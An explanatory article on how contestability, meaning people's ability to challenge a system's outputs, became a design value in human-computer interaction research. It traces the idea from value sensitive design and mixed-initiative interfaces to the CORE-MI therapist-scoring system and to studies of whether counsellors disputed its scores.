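# How contestability became a design value in human-computer interaction research

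## What is contestability, and how did designers handle disagreement with machines before 2017?

A computer system is contestable if people can challenge its outputs or workings and have the challenge considered. The idea of contestability comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. Between 2017 and 2019 a small group of designers, computer scientists and legal scholars argued for "designing for contestability", which means building the information, tools and procedures for challenge into a system from the start.

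Suppose that a counsellor records a session with a client who wants to drink less, and software analyses the recording and gives her a low score for empathy. She thinks the score is wrong. She suspects that her long silences lowered it, but they were deliberate, and the client used them to reach a decision. The system is contestable if she can attach an objection to the score, give her reasons, and count on a review by somebody with the power to correct the score or the software. The reviewer may still side with the software after listening to the recording. This case is hypothetical, but it is close to that of CORE-MI, the research system that prompted the 2017 paper on contestability.

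The score is a machine-learning prediction. Programmers gave the software many sessions that human raters had already scored, rather than a written rule for what empathy sounds like. The software finds patterns in those sessions and applies those patterns to new recordings. This method can do well on average but badly on one session, so the counsellor may complain either that this score is wrong or that the software measures empathy in the wrong way.

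If the counsellor's supervisor uses the score to decide whether she needs more training, the software is a decision-support system, which gives a professional a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. The counsellor is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Unlike the counsellor, who can see the screen, a patient whose doctor consults a risk calculator may never learn that the calculator exists. Because a disputed score usually involves several people, much of the discussion of contestability took place in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people work together through computers.

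Contestability overlaps with qualities that researchers had discussed for longer. Transparency is openness about a system's existence, data, rules or outputs, and the counsellor has some of it if her employer shows her the score. Explainability is a system's ability to give people understandable reasons for its outputs, such as a note that she rarely repeated the client's words back to him. Both would help her frame an objection, but neither gives her a way to submit it. In human-in-the-loop review, a person sees a machine's output and can accept or reject it before it takes effect. The supervisor might do this without ever hearing from the counsellor.

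The 2017 paper, by the designer Tad Hirsch and colleagues, described contestability as "humans challenging machine predictions", and *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) still uses that wording. In his 2008 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Contestational Design*, Hirsch had described openly partisan design work for political activists, such as TXTmob, a text-message system for protesters at the 2004 American party conventions. Contestational design equips one side in a political conflict, whereas contestability concerns challenges to the system itself. The similar names are not evidence that one idea grew out of the other.

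### What makes something a design value

A design value is a quality, such as privacy or accountability, that designers treat as a goal in its own right, alongside speed and ease of use. Value sensitive design, the framework that did most to spell out this way of thinking, is a method for accounting for human values throughout the design of a technology. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value broadly, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", but focus on values with ethical import.

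Friedman and colleagues use an example from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen to distinguish these values from usability. In the example, a computer system looks for fraud among people who apply for unemployment benefit by asking them many personal questions and checking their answers for inconsistencies. The system could be easy to use and still be unacceptable because it invades privacy. An applicant whose two answers only looked inconsistent might also complain that they had no chance to explain them. That complaint would be about contestability, but Friedman and colleagues discuss the example only in terms of privacy.

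Their account of web cookies (small files through which a website recognises a returning browser) shows how a value turns into a feature. The researchers first defined informed consent as requiring disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and a clear opportunity to agree or decline. They then measured Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria over five years from 1995. The browsers had improved, but they still did not tell users what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, and still accepted every cookie by default. The team then redesigned the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived and a click opened the controls for it. Tests during this work led the team to add another criterion, that asking for consent should distract people as little as possible. Anyone who wanted to make contestability a design value would likewise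 have to define it, set criteria for it, and build mechanisms that people can try out.

The 2006 chapter does not include contestability in its table of thirteen values or in the shorter list at the start of the chapter. The values in the table are human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability, trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, courtesy, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability.

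The table does include some related values. Friedman and colleagues define accountability as the properties that make it possible to trace an action to the person or institution responsible for it. That would tell the counsellor who is responsible for the score, but it wouldn't oblige them to listen to her. They define autonomy as people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways that they believe will help them reach their goals. This affects how freely she can run her sessions much more than what she can do about somebody else's verdict on them. Informed consent gives people a say before something happens, while the counsellor's dispute starts afterwards. The chapter presents the table as a prompt for designers and expressly not as a complete list, so we can conclude from the missing word that contestability had no separate standing among the values this school discussed most often, but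 not that the school thought it unimportant.

One of the chapter's case studies, on UrbanSim, comes fairly close to it. UrbanSim is a simulation of land use and transport for planners and residents to use in debates over roads and housing. Its developers took accountability to mean that the people affected should be able to check whether the simulation reflects their values, judge its validity and decide how far to trust its output. They published the source code, bug reports and feature requests. They also started the model with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, ran it forward to 1994 and compared the output with what had happened. A resident who believed that the model neglected walking could have used this material to argue the point. This goes well beyond tracing an action to its author, but it is a standard for scrutiny and does not require the developers to answer objections.

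Value sensitive design also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without interacting with either. This distinction matters for who gets to object. Friedman and colleagues observe that designers of medical records systems often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients. Like those patients, many decision subjects are indirect stakeholders.

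### Direct control and override

Designers had practical ways of handling disagreement with machines well before they had a general name for it. The simplest was to leave the user in charge. In a direct-manipulation interface, people act on visible objects such as files, buttons and calendar entries, and the software carries out those actions. When a program acts by itself, an override lets the user cancel or replace the result. For example, if a word processor wrongly corrects an unusual surname, the writer can type the name again.

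Override takes effect at once, and the writer doesn't have to explain her change to anyone. She is also the right person to decide, because the letter is hers. But her reason goes unrecorded, so unless someone has added a way to store corrections, the same mistake can return in the next letter and in everyone else's. Only people with access to the controls can override the system. The counsellor might delete the empathy score from her own screen, but the supervisor's copy would remain.

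Saying no also takes attention, as the cookie study showed. In Internet Explorer, users had to decline third-party cookies one at a time. Friedman and colleagues warn that people who face too many such requests may grow numb to them, or start accepting and declining by rote. A decline button is therefore weak evidence that users have thought about the question.

### Mixed-initiative systems

During the 1990s, interface researchers publicly debated how much to automate. Some wanted software "agents" that would sense what users were doing and act for them, while others wanted better tools for users to act themselves. Mixed-initiative interaction was an attempt to combine the two. The computer scientist Marti Hearst, introducing a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues titled *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), describes it as a flexible strategy in which person and computer each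 contribute what they are best suited to, at the most appropriate time. Her example is AIDE, a program that suggests next steps to a person exploring a dataset and also follows their directions. Jiang and Arkin (2015) reported that researchers still had no agreed definition of the term.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described the approach most fully for interface designers in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The paper lists twelve principles, several of which concern what happens when the software gets things wrong. Horvitz argues that users should be able to start and stop an automated service directly, turn down an offer of help with little effort, and refine a result that is only partly right.

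His worked example is LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. When a user opens a message, LookOut uses a text classifier to estimate the probability that she will want to look at her calendar or make an appointment. The researchers first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut does nothing, displays a question, or fills in a draft appointment, which the user can edit before saving. If the text contains no clear date, the program opens the most likely week instead of picking a day. In one mode, an animated character makes the offer aloud. The user can answer "not now" or close the message, and the character then nods and disappears.

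The rule for choosing between action and inaction comes from decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal *G* (here, scheduling a meeting), given the text of the message. Let *A* stand for automatic action, and let *u* be the value of an outcome to the user on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

- expected value of acting = *p* × *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*A*, not *G*)
- expected value of not acting = *p* × *u*(not *A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(not *A*, not *G*)

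The program should act when the first quantity is larger. Setting the two equal gives the threshold probability, *p*\*. If *c* is the utility lost through an unwanted intervention, *u*(not *A*, not *G*) − *u*(*A*, not *G*), and *b* is the utility gained from a wanted one, *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(not *A*, *G*), then *p*\* = *c* / (*c* + *b*). With made-up values of 0.75 for *c* and 0.25 for *b*, the program should act only if the probability exceeds 75%. If a better "no" button makes mistakes less harmful and lowers *c* to 0.25, the threshold falls to 50%.

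In this model, an easy way to refuse protects the user from a bad guess and justifies the program in acting on weaker evidence. This is sensible for calendars because the only thing in doubt is what the user wants, and the user's own answer settles that. But a counsellor's word cannot settle whether she was empathetic, since she has a stake in the answer and her supervisor may reasonably see the session differently. They need to exchange reasons and have somebody judge them, and the calculation does not represent either step. Horvitz does want automated services to keep learning from what users do, so a refusal might improve later guesses, but the program would still record only that the user refused, and not the reasons.

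### Programs that criticised a doctor's plan

Medicine had produced another answer some years earlier, one centred on reasons. The first medical expert systems, such as MYCIN in the 1970s, gave advice by applying expert rules to a patient's case. Miller (1983), in *ATTENDING*, complained that systems for medical decision-making were in effect designed to tell physicians what to do. In his own program, ATTENDING, an anaesthetist instead supplied a plan for managing a patient's anaesthesia before an operation, and the program critiqued it. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, explained that the method centred on identifying, assessing and discussing the plan's risks and the trade-offs between them, as when a choice that lowers one danger raises another.

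Miller thought that doctors might accept this more readily than instructions, and that it might avoid certain social, medical and legal drawbacks, but the design alone could not confirm either hope. The developers of TraumAID, a tool for the first phase of treating severe injuries, had already built and evaluated a system that could generate treatment plans before they considered how to communicate the plans so that physicians would act on them. *Critiquing*, a report on the project, describes their proposal that the physician state the actions she intended to take and the program respond with comments. The approach was still being developed in 2010, when *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* described ASTI 3, which checks prescriptions against five guidelines on cardiovascular risk and generates a text explaining why a doctor should not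 prescribe a treatment that the guidelines do not recommend. Its developers were planning a randomised trial to test its effect on doctors and patients.

Disagreement matters more in critiquing systems than in the other older approaches. The doctor commits to a plan before she sees any comments, so she has her own view to defend, and the program responds to the specific points where the two differ. *Medical Critiquing Systems*, a history of the approach, describes the aim as checking human reasoning rather than replacing it.

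However, the program critiques the doctor's plan, whereas contestability requires a way for people to challenge the program. A doctor who thinks the critique is mistaken can ignore it, and that may be enough for her, because the plan is still hers to carry out. The method, as the TraumAID report defines it, doesn't include a reply that corrects the program, and the patient, who is the decision subject, has no role in the exchange. The counsellor with the low score has fewer options than the doctor, because the software evaluates her session after it ends and the score stays on her record even if she ignores it.

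## Why did a tool for scoring psychotherapists need a way to be challenged?

In a short 2017 paper, *Designing Contestability*, Hirsch, Merced, Narayanan, Imel and Atkins proposed contestability as a principle for systems that evaluate people. They drew it from their work on CORE-MI, the Counselor Observer Ratings Expert for Motivational Interviewing. They were building this software to score therapists, and they wanted therapists to be able to dispute the scores. Hirsch was a designer, Narayanan was an engineer who worked on speech, and Imel and Atkins were psychotherapy researchers.

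Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for behaviour change, often used with people who drink heavily or take drugs. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing and avoids lecturing him. Much of the skill lies in how she words single sentences. She might ask an open question ("Tell me about your family") or offer a reflection, a statement that restates something he said or implied. Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021) cite evidence in *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* that specific skills of this kind correlate with client outcomes, and that counsellors do not maintain them without continuing feedback.

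That feedback takes a lot of time to produce, because a trained rater has to listen to a recording and label what the counsellor did. *Rate My Therapist*, a study of automated empathy scoring, estimates that a 20-minute segment takes 85 minutes or more, including the time to train the rater. In *Scaling up the evaluation of psychotherapy* (Atkins, Steyvers and colleagues, 2014), three part-time raters trained for about three months, then took about nine months to code the study's sessions. Ordinary clinics can't do this routinely, so most counsellors get little or no guidance on the quality of their work after their initial training. The team built CORE-MI to provide that guidance.

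### From a recording to a report

CORE-MI turns an audio recording of a session into a web page of scores. Flemotomos and colleagues, who include four of the 2017 paper's five authors, give the fullest description of the stages, for a later version of the system. After the client and the counsellor consent, the counsellor starts recording. The software separates speech from silence and background noise and sorts the speech into two voices. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text, and another program works out which voice is the counsellor's. The software then splits the transcript into utterances, each expressing one complete thought, so a long sentence may contain several.

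Next, a text classifier gives each of the counsellor's utterances a code from the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, a manual that human raters use. The manual separates open questions from closed ones, and simple reflections from complex ones. If a client says "The court sent me here", the reply "That's why you're here" is a simple reflection. "This wasn't your choice to be here" is a complex one, because it adds meaning the client left unspoken.

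Some codes count against the counsellor. Telling a client to attend 90 meetings in 90 days is coded as advice without permission. "Sure you can" is coded as a confrontation if the client has just said he doesn't feel able to do something. A counsellor could fairly call that encouragement, so she may disagree with the software even when it has applied the manual correctly.

The software then summarises the session. Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, describe four scores:

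- Adherence is the ratio of adherent behaviours, such as reflections and open questions, to non-adherent ones, such as unsolicited advice and confrontation.
- Spirit is an overall rating of how supportive the counsellor was.
- Empathy is an overall rating of her efforts to understand the client's point of view.
- Fidelity combines the other measures and the counts of behaviours into one figure.

*Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools*, a survey of prospective psychotherapists, gives a slightly different list of six measures. It includes the percentages of questions that were open and reflections that were complex, and it expresses adherence as a percentage instead of a ratio. In both lists, adherence comes from counting coded utterances, while empathy and spirit are judgements of the whole session.

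Finally, the counsellor opens the report in a web browser. David Atkins writes in an abstract in the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research* (2018) that she can compare her scores with clinical standards, read the transcript, and follow how emotionally aroused each person's voice sounded during the session. *Design feasibility of an automated, machine-learning based feedback system for motivational interviewing* (2019) describes the same two levels of feedback, with metrics for the session and a code for each turn of talk.

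Atkins reports that the team developed and tested CORE-MI on 1,825 sessions of motivational interviewing. Human raters had coded 356 of these in detail, and the team used their codes to train the algorithms, which analyzed both the words and the sound of the voices.

### How closely did the scores match human judgement?

The most detailed comparison with human raters is Atkins and colleagues' 2014 test of a predecessor of CORE-MI. The predecessor, a labelled topic model, used typed transcripts without audio. It learned which words and short phrases tended to go with each code. "Sounds like", for example, was typical of reflections. The researchers used 148 sessions from five earlier trials, with about 30,000 turns of talk and a million words. They split the sessions into ten groups and tested the model on each group after training it on the other nine.

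Three raters had each coded the same 31 sessions, so the researchers could check whether the model's codes matched the raters' codes as closely as the raters' codes matched each other. They measured agreement across whole sessions with the intraclass correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure for the whole session | Agreement among human raters | Agreement of the model with human raters |
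|---|---|---|
| Ratio of reflections to questions | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Percentage of questions that were open | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Percentage of reflections that were complex | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The model did fairly well on the ratio of reflections to questions and on open questions, but failed on complex reflections. It usually identified reflections correctly but often got their type wrong. For example, it labelled "Well it sounds like you use it in a way that's pretty controlled" a simple reflection, while the raters coded it as complex. Other errors occurred because the model, unlike the raters, did not have the audio. It labelled "So you are you do have housing now" a closed question, while the raters coded it as a reflection.

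These are not CORE-MI's own figures, and CORE-MI should have avoided some of these errors because it also used vocal features. But Atkins's abstract reports only preliminary analyses of CORE-MI's codes, which suggested that the system could distinguish novices from experts. This is a fairly weak test, because a tool could separate the two groups on average and still be badly wrong about one novice's session.

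The empathy scores are open to a particular doubt. Atkins cites an earlier prototype for rating empathy from audio among the work behind CORE-MI's algorithms. Flemotomos and colleagues point out that the prototype's developers had tested it on sessions from the two extremes of the scale, where it only had to tell high empathy from low. The test did not cover counsellors in between, who are presumably the majority.

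The 2014 results also suggest what a good challenge to a score should include. The model came closer to human reliability when the researchers added up its codes over a session than when they checked it turn by turn, perhaps because errors in single turns partly cancel out. A counsellor who reads her transcript may therefore find many wrong codes behind a session score that is roughly right. To show that the score is wrong, she has to recalculate it with the corrected codes, because a list of errors shows only that the software miscoded some of her words.

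Some turns also have no single correct code. The human raters agreed only moderately about complex reflections, and when they gave different codes to the same turn, Atkins and colleagues treated all of those codes as correct for training. If a counsellor disputes the code given to such a turn, a reviewer has to make a judgement that another expert might not share.

She might also accept every code but dispute whether the score matters. Atkins and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 36 studies in which the average correlation between ratings of therapists and patients' outcomes was close to zero. The results ranged from −0.40 to 0.73, which they attribute to small samples, and they describe the findings for motivational interviewing as promising. Still, a high fidelity score shows that the counsellor followed the method, but doesn't show whether she helped this client.

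### Incentives, legibility and contestation

*Designing Contestability* identifies three design issues in CORE-MI. One is incentives, or what therapists stand to gain and lose by using the tool. A therapist who wants to improve has reason to welcome feedback she would otherwise never get. But a National Institutes of Health grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, lists quality assurance as a purpose of CORE-MI, alongside training and supervision. Quality assurance benefits the clinic, and it gives the therapist a reason to fear the same feedback.

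When a system depends on its users for corrections, their incentives matter. A person who rates films honestly gets better suggestions, so she benefits from making the system more accurate. But a therapist whose employer reads her scores benefits from a higher score whether or not it is more accurate. She may not report errors in her favour, or may choose her easiest sessions to record.

Another issue is legibility, by which the authors meant how far users can make sense of a system's behaviour, even if its inner workings stay hidden. A therapist needs to know what "adherence" refers to, which of her utterances lowered her score, and what she said at those moments, but she doesn't need to understand the classifier's mathematics. Without this information, she can only complain that the score feels wrong, and her supervisor has little reason to trust that feeling over the score.

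Legibility may also show the counsellor in the earlier example that she was wrong to suspect that her long silences had lowered her empathy score. In the version that Flemotomos and colleagues describe, the software filters out silence at the start and predicts the scores from the transcript. A silence has no code of its own, so she would do better to look at what she said before and after it. She might then object that the system cannot credit a well-judged pause, which is a more serious criticism than her original one.

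The authors gave two reasons why therapists would need a way to contest their scores. They expected the models to stay fallible even as they improved, and they thought supervisors or insurers might act on the scores. The reasons are strongest together, because a therapist can ignore a wrong score if nobody acts on it. If a supervisor uses that score to decide who needs retraining, or an insurer uses it to decide whom to pay, she can lose income or her job.

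The paper uses Netflix to show why a familiar solution, letting users override the system, would not work for therapists. A viewer who doesn't fancy a recommended film can pick another without anyone else having to agree. A therapist who disagrees with her score needs her supervisor to change his mind, and he has more power than she does and a report that looks objective.

The authors therefore asked for a way for therapists to build a case, which an override button does not provide. The therapist would need evidence, such as the recording and the transcript behind a disputed code. She would need to annotate the record at the moment she disputes, so that the supervisor does not have to search an hour of audio for it. She would also need room for a counter-narrative, her own account of what happened in the session and why she acted as she did.

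Somebody must then examine the case, which brings back part of the work that the software was supposed to remove. A supervisor who carefully reviews a whole disputed session does much the same job as a human rater. This is manageable if therapists dispute few sessions or limit their objections to a few utterances. But a clinic that installed the software because it had no time to listen to recordings would find it hard to hear many appeals.

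### A worked example

The numbers and events in this example are invented. CORE-MI analyses a session and finds 18 adherent utterances and 6 non-adherent ones. The adherence ratio is 18 / 6 = 3. The clinic expects at least 4, so the supervisor proposes that the counsellor repeat a training course.

She opens the transcript and looks up the six utterances. The speech recogniser got two of them wrong. She had told the client, "It's up to you whether you quit or cut down", which stresses his freedom to choose and counts in her favour. The recogniser lost the first half of the sentence, and the software coded what remained as an order. Later she asked, "Would it be all right if I made a suggestion?" before giving advice. The recogniser garbled her question, so she appeared to give the advice without permission.

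She marks both places and the supervisor listens to them. He agrees, and the two utterances move from the non-adherent column to the adherent one.

| | Adherent | Non-adherent | Ratio | Percentage adherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the software coded the session | 18 | 6 | 3 | 75% |
| After correcting two errors that hurt the counsellor | 20 | 4 | 5 | 83% |
| If the two errors had helped her instead | 16 | 8 | 2 | 67% |

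The software was wrong about only 2 of 24 utterances, but correcting them raised the ratio from 3 to 5, past the clinic's threshold. If a session has *a* adherent and *n* non-adherent utterances, relabelling *k* of the non-adherent ones as adherent changes the ratio from *a* / *n* to (*a* + *k*) / (*n* − *k*). The correction raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so its effect is large when *n* is small. The same correction looks smaller if the score is the percentage of utterances that are adherent. How much an error hurts the counsellor therefore depends partly on how the designers chose to summarise the session, and she might reasonably contest that choice too.

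The last row of the table shows an error that nobody is likely to report. If the software had wrongly coded two utterances in her favour, the true ratio would have been 2, and she would have had no reason to look for the mistakes. If clinics corrected only the errors that counsellors complained about, the scores would drift upwards. A reviewer can guard against this by checking a sample of the favourable codes too.

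Now suppose the client was drunk. He lost the thread of the conversation, and the counsellor spent the last ten minutes telling him firmly not to drive home. Those instructions are the four utterances still in the non-adherent column. The software transcribed and coded them correctly, since the manual counts a direct order as a departure from motivational interviewing. Her ratio remains 5, and even perfect speech recognition wouldn't change it.

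Most supervisors would say she did the right thing, but she can't express this by correcting a code, because no code is wrong. If the system let her dispute only individual labels, she would have to drop the point or falsely claim that the labels were mistaken. She needs another way to respond, such as a written note that stays with the report and that the supervisor must read before acting on the report. The recording can support her note if the client's speech is audibly slurred. The authors' request for a counter-narrative covers this situation, and she would still need one if the model were more accurate.

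### Four strategies, some built and some planned

The 2017 paper ends with four strategies for making systems like CORE-MI accountable to the people they evaluate. One is to improve accuracy through phased deployment. The developers would start with expert users, in places that encourage feedback, and correct the system before relying on it more widely. Phased deployment was under way. In a pilot, 20 counsellors held ten-minute sessions with actors playing clients, so no real client or career depended on the results. The grant summary on Grantome describes a further stage, in which the team would install and calibrate CORE-MI at the University of Utah Counseling Center. Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* reports that, by July 2018, a university training clinic and a network of opioid treatment facilities were using the technology.

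The developers also learned to withhold scores when the transcript is poor. The later version checks the transcript's quality, and if it falls below certain thresholds, the counsellor gets an error message instead of a report. This might happen if the room was noisy or the two voices were too alike for the software to tell apart. The check prevents some disputes, but it would not have helped in the invented example, where a generally good transcript contained two damaging mistakes.

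A weakness of phased deployment is that each phase can bring in people unlike those in the last. In the University of Minnesota's *Comparing Human and Artificial Intelligence Coding of Motivational Interviewing Skills* (2025), researchers took the technology outside psychotherapy, using Lyssn, the commercial successor to CORE-MI, to score child welfare workers on a single scale from 0 to 12. They approximated conversations by editing together separate video responses from clients and workers. Good agreement with human raters in a student counselling centre would be only indirect evidence of how well the software works in a setting like that.

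The second strategy is to make scores legible down to the transcript, so that a therapist can trace a summary score to the utterances behind it. The team had built this into the report, and it also affected the engineering. Flemotomos and colleagues considered whether a single model could predict codes directly from the sound, but they chose a chain of separate stages, partly because this produces a transcript that a user can compare with the codes. They expected this to make clinicians trust the system more.

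Tracing works well for adherence, where the therapist can count the utterances again herself. It helps much less with empathy, because the software predicts that rating for the whole session rather than adding it up from individual utterances. The counsellor with the low empathy score is therefore disputing one of the hardest scores to break down. She can point to passages where she understood the client well, but she can't show which passage lowered the score.

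The authors also proposed modules to train people to interpret and use the system, though these were only a plan in 2017. The training would matter at least as much for supervisors as for therapists, since a supervisor who knows that the software confuses types of reflection is less likely to base a judgment of a therapist on its reflection scores. But it depends on an employer who sets aside time for it and wants staff to know the tool's faults.

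The fourth strategy, also a plan at the time, was continued monitoring. Users would be able to ask questions and record their disagreements with the system, and the developers would watch for misuse and for harmful patterns across many cases. This could reveal problems that a single complaint would not. For instance, if counsellors with one regional accent kept disputing the transcripts, the developers would have reason to suspect that the speech recogniser handled that accent poorly.

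Parts of this appeared later. The 2021 platform lets users attach notes and comments to utterances or moments in the recording. *Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs*, a study of a related supervision platform, describes comments on the whole session and comments linked to a point in the video. A counsellor could use the first kind to explain that her client was drunk and the second to mark a transcription error. However, Flemotomos and colleagues present comments as an aid to self-assessment and supervision, and letting users comment does not by itself require anyone to reply.

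The authors called their recommendations tentative. They based them on one system that was still in development, and they had not yet tried the training modules or the monitoring. The 2018 study later added interviews with counsellors who had seen their own CORE-MI reports.

Four of the five authors, Hirsch, Narayanan, Imel and Atkins, also came to have a commercial interest in the technology. By 2021, Flemotomos and colleagues listed them as co-founders with equity in Lyssn, which sells tools for training and supervising counsellors. A grant summary for the company on Grantome identifies CORE-MI as the prototype that earlier public funding had produced. This interest does not obviously count against the proposal, because developers who wanted only to protect their product would be unlikely to draw attention to its errors. But the recommendation also suited the business, since therapists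 may accept a tool more readily if they can dispute it. The authors' position may also have led them to focus more on how clinics should score therapists by machine than on whether they should.

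## Did therapists challenge the machine's scores?

Some therapists did challenge the scores, at least in conversation. The main evidence is *It's hard to argue with a computer*, a 2018 study for which Hirsch and colleagues recruited 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors. Each counsellor held a mock motivational interviewing session, which CORE-MI recorded, then saw the software's report on it and discussed the report in an interview.

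Ten participants found the layout clean and simple, but some had difficulty working out what the measures meant. A counsellor who doesn't understand the measures may like the report and still be unable to say what is wrong with it. The reports led 18 participants to reflect on their use of particular techniques, 9 on how well they had performed, and 7 on what they could improve. All 21 thought CORE-MI could be useful for feedback and supervision, especially to guide conversations between trainees and supervisors. Four worried that workplaces might misuse it.

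Novices seemed willing to accept the scores because they saw the software as objective, while experienced counsellors seemed more likely to question a score that did not fit their own impression of the session. The paper's title comes from a remark by one of the therapists, which Hirsch repeated in Northeastern University's announcement of the results. Hirsch attributed the therapists' trust to extensive news coverage of artificial intelligence and the public's generally good opinion of it. But experienced counsellors read the same news, so this doesn't explain why novices were more willing to accept their scores. A likelier reason is that experienced counsellors can compare a session with many earlier ones and form their own view of it.

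In the same announcement, the university put the model's accuracy at about 90% compared with a human expert, but didn't specify what the figure measures. If it referred to single utterances, a session with 24 coded utterances would contain two or three errors on average. In the invented example above, correcting two errors out of 24 raised the counsellor's adherence ratio from 3 to 5. So a novice who hears "90%" could easily be wrong to conclude that her own score is about right. Hirsch encouraged therapists to speak up when they disagreed with the software.

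### How much weight the interviews can bear

Hirsch and colleagues describe the study as a qualitative evaluation. The contrast between novices and experienced counsellors is an impression from interviews with groups of 10 and 11 people, and two or three unusually deferential novices could have created much of it. The pattern is plausible and worth testing, but it isn't a reliable basis for estimating how many novices in general would accept a wrong score.

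The scores had no consequences because the sessions were mock ones. Real consequences could make people more or less likely to challenge a score. A counsellor who faces retraining has a stronger reason to object than a volunteer in a study, but she also has a stronger reason not to annoy the supervisor who will write her next evaluation.

The eight evaluators had also built the tool, and they included the Lyssn co-founders Hirsch, Atkins and Imel. People are often polite about a product when they talk to its makers, which is a reason to discount the praise, which Northeastern's announcement called "overwhelmingly positive", more than the criticism. If anything, the experienced counsellors' doubts are more credible because they raised them with people who might not have wanted to hear criticism.

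Most importantly for contestability, the study did not measure disputes. A counsellor can question a score in an interview without effort or risk, but to dispute one at work she has to find the evidence and present it to someone with power over her. We also can't tell from the interviews whether the counsellors who questioned their scores were right.

### Who would use a means of challenge?

The 2017 paper proposed tools, such as annotations and a counter-narrative, for therapists who already believe their scores are wrong. If the 2018 pattern holds, many novices would see no reason to use them, because they would think of the score as an objective measurement. Novices also tend to have the least standing at work, and a trainee's supervisor may decide whether she qualifies. The people whom a wrong score could hurt most may therefore be the least likely to contest it. This resembles automation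 bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong, except that a novice may have little other evidence.

Unequal use of a dispute procedure would also distort what developers learn from it. Suppose the software gives wrongly low scores to 20 novices and 20 experienced counsellors. Ten of the experienced counsellors but only two of the novices dispute their scores, and reviewers correct all 12. That leaves 10 experienced counsellors and 18 novices with wrong scores. Developers reading the dispute records would see five times as many errors among experienced counsellors and might conclude that the software works well for novices. The 2017 paper's plan to monitor disagreements for harmful patterns is vulnerable to this problem.

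But perhaps novices are right to defer. If the software scores a session more accurately than a beginner can, she should usually accept its score, and an experienced counsellor who rejects it may be overconfident. Research on how well therapists judge themselves gives this objection some support. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which therapists, especially the less competent ones, overestimated their competence. It also cites a trial in which therapists grew more confident, but their confidence was unrelated to independent raters' assessments of their competence.

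However, the same review cites another study in which trainees tended to underestimate themselves. Such a trainee might accept a wrongly low score because it confirms what she already feared. A weak therapist, meanwhile, may dispute an accurate score, so neither acceptance nor objection is a good guide to whether a score is correct. The only way to find out is for somebody competent to listen to the recording.

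A clinic could make its procedure depend less on confidence by asking each counsellor to rate her own session before she sees the software's scores, much as the medical critiquing systems had the doctor commit to a plan first. A novice would then have her own judgement on record, and a large gap between the two ratings could trigger a review without her having to complain. The clinic could also review a random sample of novices' sessions. Neither measure would help much if the reviewer also deferred to the software.

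### Willingness to use the tool, and actual use

The 2019 feasibility study of CORE-MI also had 21 participants, apparently the same people, and tested whether they found the system usable. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health*, a review of training technologies, reports that more than 80% of them (at least 17 people) said the system was easy to use and that they intended to adopt it in their own practice.

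These are good results for a prototype, but they have little bearing on contestability. A counsellor can find a report easy to use because she never tries to dispute it. Her intention to adopt a tool after one short practice session is also weak evidence that she would use it in a busy clinic.

*Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs* (2024) gives a better picture of actual use. It describes how counsellors at an opioid treatment programme in Seattle tried Lyssn's platform for nine months. Most of the programme's counsellors had never recorded and reviewed their own work, and supervisors judged their performance largely by reading their paperwork. The researchers approached 27 counsellors and later some new hires. Eleven counsellors and two supervisors joined the study.

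The 11 counsellors recorded 426 sessions. Three of them made 287 of the recordings, while five made fewer than ten each. The researchers estimated that 7,920 sessions were possible, which puts the share recorded at about 5%. This somewhat understates the counsellors' use, because the researchers assumed that all 11 worked there for the full nine months, but six left during the pilot. Patients also had to consent to each recording. Still, many of these volunteers hardly used the platform, and counsellors who did not volunteer would probably have used it less.

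The researchers held separate focus groups for the counsellors and the supervisors, two for each, so that both could speak freely. Counsellors were mostly enthusiastic. One liked the idea of having a score to beat, as in a video game, and another wanted feedback more often than the three times a year that a supervisor might provide. But they saw the full report of scores only as a demonstration and discussed hypothetically how they would use it. The focus groups therefore don't show what counsellors would do about a score they thought was unfair.

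The supervisors found it easy to give feedback to counsellors who were doing well and harder to give it to those who were not, and they thought objective information from the report would help with the harder conversations. Counsellors are most likely to disagree in those conversations, but a supervisor who brings the report because it seems objective may have made up his mind before hearing their side.

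The study suggests that the same quality has a benefit, since routine use of the software could reduce favouritism in evaluations, or at least the suspicion of it. This is a fair argument, and it means the score could help people with little power as well as threaten them. A novice whose supervisor dislikes her could point to a good score as evidence in her favour. But if everyone treats the score as beyond dispute, a bad one will count against her just as heavily.

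One supervisor guessed that newer counsellors might be more open to having their sessions observed because they were still learning. That guess fits the 2018 finding. The supervisors also wondered whether other staff would fear being judged or getting into trouble.

Counsellors also worried that the police or child welfare organisations might subpoena the recordings. A counsellor who wants to contest a score needs the recording as evidence, but if it is kept, other people could use it against her or her client. She might reasonably want the clinic to delete recordings quickly, even though old scores would then be impossible to check.

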